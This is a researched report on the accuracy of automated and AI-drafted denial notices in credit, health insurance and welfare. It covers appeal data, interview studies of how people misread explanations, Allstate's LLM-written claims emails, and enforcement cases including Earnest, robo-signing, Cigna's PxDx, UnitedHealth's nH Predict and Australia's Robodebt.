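Many insured people don't know that they can appeal a denial outside their insurance company. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, only 40% of insured adults thought the law let them take a denial to a government agency or an outside medical expert, while 51% weren't sure and 9% thought it didn't. Among people with Marketplace plans, 34% knew. The survey covered insured adults in general, so those who had received a denial letter may have been better informed.

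#### Reasons that arrive one at a time

The Marketplace data also include the reasons insurers gave the government for refusing claims. The largest category was "other", at 36%, followed by administrative reasons such as missing information, at 25%. Lack of medical necessity made up only 5% of the reasons.

These are categories for a government form, so the patients' letters may have been more specific. California's SB 1120 and similar laws require a clinician for medical-necessity denials, which made up only 5% in this count, so they apply to few of the refused claims. Most were refused for other reasons, such as an excluded service (13%). Medical necessity probably matters more in requests for advance approval, for which insurers don't have to publish reasons.

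KFF also notes that insurers may record only the first reason they find for denying a claim. In its example, an insurer rejects a claim because the patient's name is misspelled. The doctor's office corrects the name and resubmits the claim, and the insurer rejects it again because the plan doesn't cover the service. The public housing applicants had the same problem when their letter mentioned their assets but not their home. With insurance claims, this can happen without a language model because the claims software stops checking once it finds a reason to refuse. A drafting model that accurately copied the recorded reason would still leave out any others.

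#### What appeals leave out

An appeal settles whether the insurer should pay, not whether its letter was accurate. If a letter gives the wrong reason for a correct refusal, the patient's appeal will probably fail, and the case will count as a correct denial. Appeal success rates are therefore a poor measure of errors in the reason or the wording, which are the errors a drafting model is most likely to add.

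Comparable data does not exist for credit denials. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) gives rejected applicants a right to know the reasons but no right to appeal, so there is no national count of people who contested a denial and won.

### What readers make of the reasons

A correct reason is of little use if the reader misunderstands it. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a denial notice has to let people see where their application fell short. Nobody appears to have published a study of whether notices did this for people who received real credit denials. The CFPB tested its model debt collection notices on consumers, using interviews and eye-tracking glasses, but no similar test of credit denial notices seems to be public.

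The closest substitute is an interview study by Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*. They showed nine people three explanations of why an invented applicant, Alex, had scored 31 on a request for a higher credit card limit. All nine had applied for a credit card before, and none had formal training in machine learning. The explanations were charts instead of letters, and each answered different questions:

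- The first listed how much each factor had raised or lowered Alex's score.
- The second gave the smallest set of changes that would get Alex a better result.
- The third had a curve for each factor, which showed how the score would move if only that factor changed.

Participants correctly read the information in each chart. But when the researchers asked a question that the chart couldn't answer, they rarely said that the information was missing and usually worked out an answer from their own assumptions.

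With the first chart, four of the nine assumed that a factor's effect on the current score showed what would happen if it changed. One reasoned that three factors had counted against Alex, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". That doesn't follow, because high card balances also count against people, and raising them would make things worse.

A standard denial letter contains even less information than that chart, because it lists factors without their size or direction. People who read "length of credit history" will presumably fill the gap in the same way and conclude that a longer history would get them approved. That conclusion would be wrong for Nina Costa, because the model would refuse her again if she only waited. It would be wrong even if the lender had chosen the reasons correctly and the drafting model had copied them perfectly.

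Adding advice can cause a different misunderstanding. Seven of the nine participants took the factors in the smallest set of changes to be the most important reasons for Alex's score, which isn't always so. A lender might turn someone down mainly because of a past bankruptcy, even though paying off a small loan would be just enough to win approval. If the letter mentions the loan as a helpful change, the reader could think it was the main reason. Cheon and colleagues' work suggests that lenders could add a line on what would help, but they should label it clearly and keep it apart from the legal reasons.

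#### More information didn't fix the misreadings

The researchers then put all three charts on one screen, so every answer was available. Participants tended to stick with their favorite chart and used the others to confirm what they already thought. A chatbot that supplied the right chart for each question didn't reliably help either, because it never told people their earlier reading was wrong.

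Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot that explains why the chart a person is looking at can't answer their question, then offers one that can. The language model interprets the question and picks from a fixed set of calculations. Ordinary code runs these on the decision model, so the language model doesn't make up the figures. In an online test with 316 people, this version made participants significantly better at recognising conclusions that a chart didn't support.

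Nine interviews are too few to estimate how common any misreading is, and none of the participants had money at stake. A person who needs the loan might read more carefully, or might be more eager to find advice that isn't there. But the remedy is easy to try. A lender could add a fixed sentence to its letters, such as "This list gives our reasons; changing one of them may not be enough for approval," and a lawyer would need to check it only once.

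People seem to prefer explanations that tell them what to do. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) reports participants' ratings of three kinds of explanation in two settings, one of which was a loan application. Participants rated explanations based on typical cases lowest, explanations of what would have changed the result higher, and direct instructions highest. These ratings measure how useful the text seemed. Arunkumar V found that when language models wrote advice for rejected applicants, the worst model's advice worked in only 8% of cases, so readers could rate a letter very highly even if its advice was wrong.

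### How many firms use AI to write these letters

No independent survey appears to count the lenders that use language models to write denial notices. Geng and colleagues write that lenders commonly explain their models with SHAP and similar methods. That is a general statement about the industry, and a lender can turn SHAP values into reason codes without a language model.

Regulators know more about health insurers. In 2025, 16 states surveyed 93 of them. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (Kansas Legislative Research Department, 2026) reports that 84% said they used AI or machine learning. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), the regulators' summary, gives 92% because it also counts companies that were planning or exploring its use. Both figures rest on a broad definition that includes ordinary statistical models,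 so they are poor evidence about language models.

Of the 76 companies that sold individual plans, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to approve prior authorisation requests, and only 9 to deny them. Actual use was lower. In the survey, prior authorisation was at 29% "in production", the lowest of ten business areas, compared with 62% for claims handling.

If those answers are accurate, most insurers leave refusals to people, but software could still write their letters. None of the survey's ten areas covers writing to patients, so the answers don't show whether it does. Regulators could also ask insurers whether software drafts their denial letters and whether someone reads each one before it goes out.

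In the survey, 59 insurers said they audited their AI models and 25 said they didn't. These answers were self-reported, and auditing a fraud detector wouldn't show whether a denial letter gave the right reason.

#### Allstate's claims emails

Allstate, a large US home and car insurer, is the best-documented company. *How Allstate's CIO is leaning on gen AI* (Kell, January 2025) reported that a writing tool had expanded from a test with 50 employees to all 14,000 who investigate claims. Customers were getting 50,000 messages a day, with less jargon and a more sympathetic tone. InvestmentNews' *Our insurance AI is nicer than our agents, Allstate says* reports that OpenAI's models wrote nearly all the claims emails and that staff still checked them for accuracy.

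Allstate has put this into full use, on a far larger scale than any of the experiments on reviewers. But all the public information about it comes from the company's executives, and even the reported number of staff varies. Kell gives 14,000, InvestmentNews gives 23,000, and Bloomberg Law's *Allstate CEO Says Bots Write Better Customer Emails Than Humans* (2025) gives 15,000. The figures may count different groups of employees.

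On any of these counts, each person would handle only two to four messages a day on average, so Allstate's staff should have time to check them against the claim file, but it isn't known whether they do. The company told Kell that a measure of customer experience had improved, but a kinder tone could improve that measure even if some of the facts were wrong. It hasn't published an error rate or the share of errors that staff catch. The reports also don't give the number of emails that refuse a claim. Many could be routine requests for photographs or updates on a repair, where a mistake would do the customer much less harm.

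Allstate has since expanded its plans. In August, *Allstate Introduces Large Language Model, ALLIE* (Hemenway, 2026) reported that a company-wide AI platform was still incomplete, but that chief executive Tom Wilson expected it to cut expenses and make claims handling more accurate. By November, a customer service agent was answering enquiries and a personal assistant was due in early 2027, according to *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers* (Hemenway, 2026). According to Insurance News BD's *Allstate Launches AI 'Sidekick' Pilot to Enhance Insurance Sales Agent Performance*, executives said AI-assisted claims messages to customers were already in use in 2026, so the email tool or a successor still seems to be running.

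| System | Stage | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Allstate's claims emails | Full use since about the start of 2025 | The company |
| Allstate's sales "sidekick", which prompts staff during calls | Pilot | The company |
| Allstate's customer service agent | Launched by November 2026 | The company |
| Allstate's personal assistant | In testing, due in early 2027 | The company |
| Nevada's unemployment appeal rulings | About to start in March 2026 | The agency |
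| AI for advance approval at health insurers | 29% "in production" in 2025 | Insurers, in answers to regulators |

The model behind the emails may also have changed. InvestmentNews had reported that Allstate used OpenAI's models, but in August 2026 Wilson said that the company uses only internal language models. Allstate might have switched, or it might run OpenAI's models inside its own systems. If it did switch, any accuracy checks from 2025 would need repeating, because a new model can make different mistakes when given the same instructions.

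The staff's role may also shrink. Allstate's technology chief, Zulfi Jeevanjee, told Kell that the company was being "a little bit cautious" for now but would eventually let AI hold the conversation, with "the human in the background".

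## Enforcement and court records of notices that went wrong

Companies that say their staff check letters seldom explain what the checking involves. Lawsuits and investigations can reveal this, because lawyers can demand internal records and question employees under oath. But a complaint gives only one side's account, and companies that settle usually deny wrongdoing. The evidence in the best-known cases ranges from a public inquiry's findings to allegations that no court has tested.

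### Earnest's menu of reasons

Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans, agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations of discrimination and inaccurate denial letters (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations.

*Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's settlement with Earnest, describes how employees who turned down applications by hand picked one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. The company's student loan models scored applicants partly on their education, using factors such as school rank, degree type and how often a school's former students defaulted. Various versions of the menu left out some of these factors. If the real reason was missing, the employee chose another one.

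If the model refused an applicant mainly because former students of her college often default, her letter might therefore have given "income insufficient" as the reason. Regulation B forbids this substitution, whether a person or a program makes it.

Earnest also used a model to generate reasons. Sometimes it failed to produce a specific reason for the scoring model's decision, and an employee then had to work one out "without insight as to why the model declined the application". The employee had no better basis for an answer than the language models that Geng and colleagues asked to guess a credit model's reasons, although sending doubtful cases to a person is normally sensible.

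According to the attorney general, Earnest's underwriters could in practice override the models' recommendations until 2018, and the company did not routinely record how they made these exceptions. A later reviewer might therefore have been unable to find the reason for some denials, even with access to the scoring model.

The alleged failure was in selecting the reasons, and employees were involved throughout. No court ruled on the allegations, and the settlement document doesn't give the number of wrong letters. The $2.5 million also covers the discrimination allegations, so it can't be used to calculate an amount per letter.

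#### What Massachusetts ordered

The terms on denial letters go further than Regulation B. Earnest must adopt methods to ensure it uses interpretable models for credit decisions, though the agreement doesn't define "interpretable". Earnest must confirm that its systems for choosing reasons are accurate, and it must be possible to validate each reason on every notice.

These terms resemble the CFPB's position on validation, which the agency had withdrawn two months earlier. They bind only Earnest, but they show that a state can obtain such terms by agreement even when federal guidance no longer includes them.

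Earnest must also keep each application's inputs, the model's prediction and a record of how it used that prediction. A reviewer could use these records to rerun the decision and test the reason in the letter. The agreement doesn't require anyone to read letters before they go out, which seems right for this failure, because a careful reader would have found nothing odd about "income insufficient".

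The company must review its own compliance, fix any problems and report to the attorney general, then report annually for three more years. It doesn't have to publish these reports, so the public may never learn how accurate the new letters are.

### Robo-signing in the foreclosure crisis

In states where lenders must sue to foreclose, a bank employee usually signs a sworn written statement, called an affidavit, that the borrower is in default and owes a certain amount. The employee claims to know this from the bank's records. If the borrower doesn't respond, the judge may have little other evidence.

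After the 2008 financial crisis, banks produced these papers in enormous numbers. Jeffrey Stephan, who led a document team at GMAC Mortgage, testified in December 2009 that he signed about 10,000 documents a month. That is about one a minute if he did nothing else during a 40-hour week. In a later deposition in Maine, he agreed that he generally didn't know what an affidavit contained beyond the figures, the borrower's name and whether he had authority to sign.

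The drafting software may have worked perfectly, but the review failed because Stephan, the reviewer, swore to knowledge he didn't have. He admitted this in testimony, which makes this one of the better-proved cases.

Employees at DocX, a document company, signed other people's names on mortgage papers, and notaries certified the signatures as genuine. DocX's former president, Lorraine Brown, pleaded guilty to fraud in 2012 over a scheme involving more than a million documents and received a five-year prison sentence.

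In February 2012 five large mortgage servicers agreed to settle with the federal government and 49 states for about $25 billion, without admitting the allegations. Most of it was relief for borrowers, such as reductions in what they owed, and about $1.5 billion went to people who had lost their homes. The servicers had to ensure that anyone who signed an affidavit had reviewed reliable evidence for it, and an independent monitor tested samples of the servicers' work.

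Foreclosure papers that nobody had read could still be right about the default. Federal bank regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files in late 2010 and found serious weaknesses in how servicers prepared documents, but only a small number of foreclosures that shouldn't have gone ahead. The sample was small compared with the millions of foreclosures in those years, and the regulators relied largely on the servicers' own files, so they could have missed a borrower whose payments the servicer had never recorded. Even so, the finding suggests that the share of documents nobody read shouldn't be treated as an error rate.

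### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The health insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check bills for certain tests and treatments. Software compares the procedure code with the patient's diagnosis code. Cigna pays automatically if the pair is on its list and otherwise sends the claim to a medical director, a doctor who works for Cigna.

Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months in 2022, according to internal records that ProPublica obtained with The Capitol Forum. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Former employees said the doctors signed off on denials in batches without seeing patient records.

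Cigna disputes this account. In a statement of 27 July 2023, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx is code-matching software, not artificial intelligence or an algorithm, and that it is used after patients have been treated. On a page responding to the story, Cigna adds that the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that 94% of the claims it reviews are paid automatically, and that medical directors review those where the codes don't match.

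Cigna could have paid 94% of claims without delay and still denied 300,000. If those denials were the remaining 6%, it would have processed 5 million claims this way and paid 4.7 million. The lawsuit is about the 300,000 denials. Patients want to know if a doctor looked at their case, and it matters little to them whether the software counts as an algorithm.

According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, Cigna says a physician individually reviews mismatched claims, which arrive no more than 50 at a time. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Both accounts describe batches of up to 50 claims, so the dispute is over how the doctors reviewed them. Time records would help settle it, much as they did for the lawyer who spent four seconds on a debt complaint.

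#### Two letters about one blood test

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had bone pain, and a blood test in 2021 confirmed that he was short of vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying in a letter signed by a medical director that the test was not "medically necessary".

According to Cigna's description of PxDx, the immediate reason for such a denial is that the diagnosis code isn't on the list for that test. Cigna says its letters to doctors explain that they can resubmit a claim with an updated code. A patient told only that a test was unnecessary is more likely to argue that it was medically necessary, when a corrected code might be enough.

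Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. This time Cigna's letter gave a specific reason: his records didn't show a previously documented vitamin D deficiency, though he needed the test to document one. An outside reviewer later found the test justified, and Cigna paid for it more than seven months after it was done.

The second letter is more worrying for anyone who hopes that human review will solve the problem. A person had apparently looked at the records, and the letter may well have given the real reason for the decision, but the reason was a bad one. A reviewer checking only that the letter matched the decision would have approved it, while an independent doctor could see that the decision was wrong.

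This is one patient's case. ProPublica reports that Cigna estimated only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

#### Where the lawsuit stands

Six patients brought a proposed class action in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) allowed part of the case to continue. At that stage, a judge mainly asks whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a valid claim.

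Claims for unpaid benefits failed because the patients hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. But the judge let some of them pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its duties in running their health plans. According to Courthouse News, he thought a process in which "a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the plan's plain language. If that reading stands, a medical director's click won't count as a doctor's determination under plans with similar wording.

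Three of the six dropped out for a different reason. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that Cigna supplied a medical officer's sworn statement, and the judge accepted that these three lacked standing because they couldn't tie the denials they had received to PxDx, the system they were suing over.

Cigna (2025) admitted in its formal answer that it had used PxDx on certain claims from two of the other patients, Randall Rentsch and Abdulhussein Abbas, and had afterwards denied some services. It denied any wrongdoing. Abbas has since left the case under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August, leaving Rentsch and one other named plaintiff.

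Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and a second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposes that the patients have until 29 October to request class certification and that Cigna's reply be due in January 2027. The existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027. The 1.2 seconds is a reported figure from internal documents, and no court has yet decided whether the practice broke the law.

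### UnitedHealth and the 90% error rate

Gene Lokken, who had a Medicare Advantage plan from a UnitedHealth company, went into hospital in May 2022 with a broken leg and ankle. He later had physical therapy, and the insurer stopped covering his care. He has since died, and his estate and other patients are suing UnitedHealth over software called nH Predict.

According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the nH Predict model compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of six million past patients to predict how much care the patient should need after leaving hospital. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth used these predictions in place of doctors' judgment and knew that the model had a 90% error rate.

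#### Where the 90% comes from

The complaint bases the figure on appeals and reports no test of the model against correct decisions. It alleges that insurers' internal appeals and federal administrative judges reverse more than 90% of denials. The plaintiffs make this claim "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for allegations their clients think are true but can't yet prove.

The 90% figure can't refer to all denials, because by the same complaint's estimate only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. As with KFF's figures on appeals, nobody knows how many of the remaining denials were wrong.

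The complaint wrongly takes its 0.2% figure from a KFF study of Marketplace plans, where appeals are much rarer than in Medicare Advantage. The high reversal rate KFF reports for Medicare Advantage doesn't show that nH Predict is to blame, because it covers the whole market, including insurers that may never have used the software.

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) makes a similar objection. The company denies the allegation and adds that the reversal figure appears to come from market-wide data, not its own plans.

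Treating only denials reversed on appeal as errors also produces the odd result that Lokken's own denial counts as correct. UnitedHealth agrees that he appealed and that it didn't cover the care he received after the denial, so his appeals apparently failed.

None of this shows that the model is accurate. The plaintiffs had no access to UnitedHealth's records when they wrote the complaint, and appeals were almost the only evidence outsiders could get. But newspapers and lawyers have repeated the 90% figure as if someone had measured it.

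#### What the staff could do

The complaint also alleges that UnitedHealth set targets to keep nursing home stays within 1% of the days predicted, and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to each patient, a reviewer who disagreed with the software would have had almost no room to depart from its prediction.

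The complaint also alleges that some patients' denial letters listed their eligibility for traditional Medicare as the sole reason they were losing coverage, and that employees refused requests for the nH Predict report, saying it was proprietary. If both allegations are true, these patients received a reason unrelated to their health and couldn't get the document that would have exposed it.

UnitedHealth denies all of this, including that it uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company bases those decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

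#### The case in 2026

The judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces them. Two survived, both based on the contract. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the patients argue that if software made those decisions, the company broke that promise.

The surviving claims therefore depend on what the insurer told its customers about human involvement. Suing on this basis would have been harder if the insurer had promised nothing about who would make decisions. The rule on lawyers' debt collection letters is similar.

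U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), from March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over much of the evidence that outsiders have lacked:

- documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions
- records of how the company's internal AI Review Board oversaw it
- performance, pay and disciplinary records for the staff who recommended care, back to November 2017

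The company doesn't have to produce the source code, data or rules. That could make it hard for the patients' experts to measure the model's error rate, although they could still compare its predictions with the staff's decisions, if those records exist.

In the same order, the court noted a Senate investigation's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth (the company behind nH Predict) and its software. That timing is better evidence about the software than the appeal figures are, although a higher denial rate doesn't necessarily mean more wrong denials.

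UnitedHealth also told the court that thousands of employees were involved in decisions to send notices ending coverage, and argued that naming them all would be a burden. The involvement of so many people counts against the idea that software worked alone, but it doesn't show that they were free to disagree with the software.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the deadlines for evidence and class certification in May. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). When UnitedHealth filed its answer in September, the court hadn't certified a class. The court has not decided the central question of whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

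### Robodebt

The best-established case is Australia's automated scheme known as Robodebt, which the government used between 2015 and 2019 to claim back welfare payments. A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023.

The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights unless the person supplied better information. Michigan's unemployment agency made the same mistake with quarterly wages.

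Before Robodebt, staff investigated many of these mismatches themselves and could ask an employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, recipients had to do that work, and some had to find records from years before. Early versions of the letters sent people to a website and left out the phone number for the staff who handled the reviews.

The main error was basing the decision on an average, which can't prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The letter's wording then made the error harder to correct. People who didn't understand what the letter required, or never received it, could end up with a debt based on the average.

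Reading each letter before posting it would have achieved little, because the letters accurately stated what the system had calculated. A lawyer who reviewed the method could have stopped the scheme. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging in this way didn't fit the legislation, but their department went ahead without changing the law.

Some recipients won appeals. In 2017 Terry Carney, a tribunal member, ruled in several cases that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt. The government didn't appeal those rulings, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other recipients had no easy way to learn about them. The scheme continued for about two more years, until the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court in November 2019.

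The court later said the government had made at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful claims against about 433,000 people. The government repaid what it had collected, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million under a 2021 settlement. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, and the central facts of the case are no longer in dispute.

### Why language-model cases may be hard to see

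None of these five cases was about a letter that a language model had written. Most of the conduct happened before lenders and insurers could have used such a model. A case about a faulty letter could also go through the courts without anyone identifying that a model had written it.

Recipients usually can't tell what produced a letter. Three of the patients who sued Cigna couldn't tie their denials to PxDx, even after journalists had described the system in detail. Someone who receives a wrong reason for a credit denial has even less information, but doesn't need to prove that software wrote it. The claim under ECOA would be that the reason was inaccurate, so the court's opinion might never mention AI.

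Many disputes also end without a public record. A lender that receives a complaint can apologise, correct the letter and change its instructions to the model. If the customer sues, the two sides may settle privately. Even a ruling can remain out of public view, as Carney's did.

Cases also take years to appear. Earnest stopped using school default rates in its refinancing model in September 2017, but the settlement covering that practice came nearly eight years later. If that delay is typical, a regulator might not resolve a case over a letter written in 2025 until the early 2030s.

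Finally, a drafting model's mistakes can differ from one letter to the next, which makes a class action harder to bring. Each recipient would have a different claim, often for a small amount, that few lawyers would take on.

### What the reviewers lacked

| Case | Where the failure was | What stood in the way of a useful review | How well established it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnest | Stated reason | Staff couldn't see why the model had declined someone, and the menu lacked some real reasons | Alleged by the state and denied; settled |
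| Robo-signing | Sworn statement of the facts | About a minute per document | Signers' own testimony and a guilty plea; the servicers settled without admitting the allegations |
| Cigna | Decision, and a vague reason | Seconds per claim and no patient file | Reported from internal records; Cigna disputes it |
| UnitedHealth | Decision, and allegedly the reason | Penalties for departing from the prediction | Alleged and denied |
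| Robodebt | Decision | Little staff checking, and officials who went ahead despite legal advice | Found by a royal commission and conceded in court |

In the first four cases, people were part of the process, or the company says they were, but they lacked, or allegedly lacked, information, time or authority. Supplying only one of these might not have helped much. Cigna's doctors could have had ten minutes per claim and still misjudged it without the patient's file, and the full file would have done little to help a UnitedHealth employee if the alleged targets were real. The Schlegels' bank also had the information, since the couple kept telling it about the mistake.

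These records can't show how common such failures are. Lawyers and journalists look for cases where something went badly wrong, so accurate letters rarely appear in the records. Even individual cases usually lack the figures needed to calculate an error rate. The Earnest settlement gives neither the number of wrong letters nor the number sent, and ProPublica's figure of 300,000 is the total number of denials, of which an unknown share were correct. A lender that has never been sued may send accurate letters, or its customers may have believed the inaccurate reasons it gave them.
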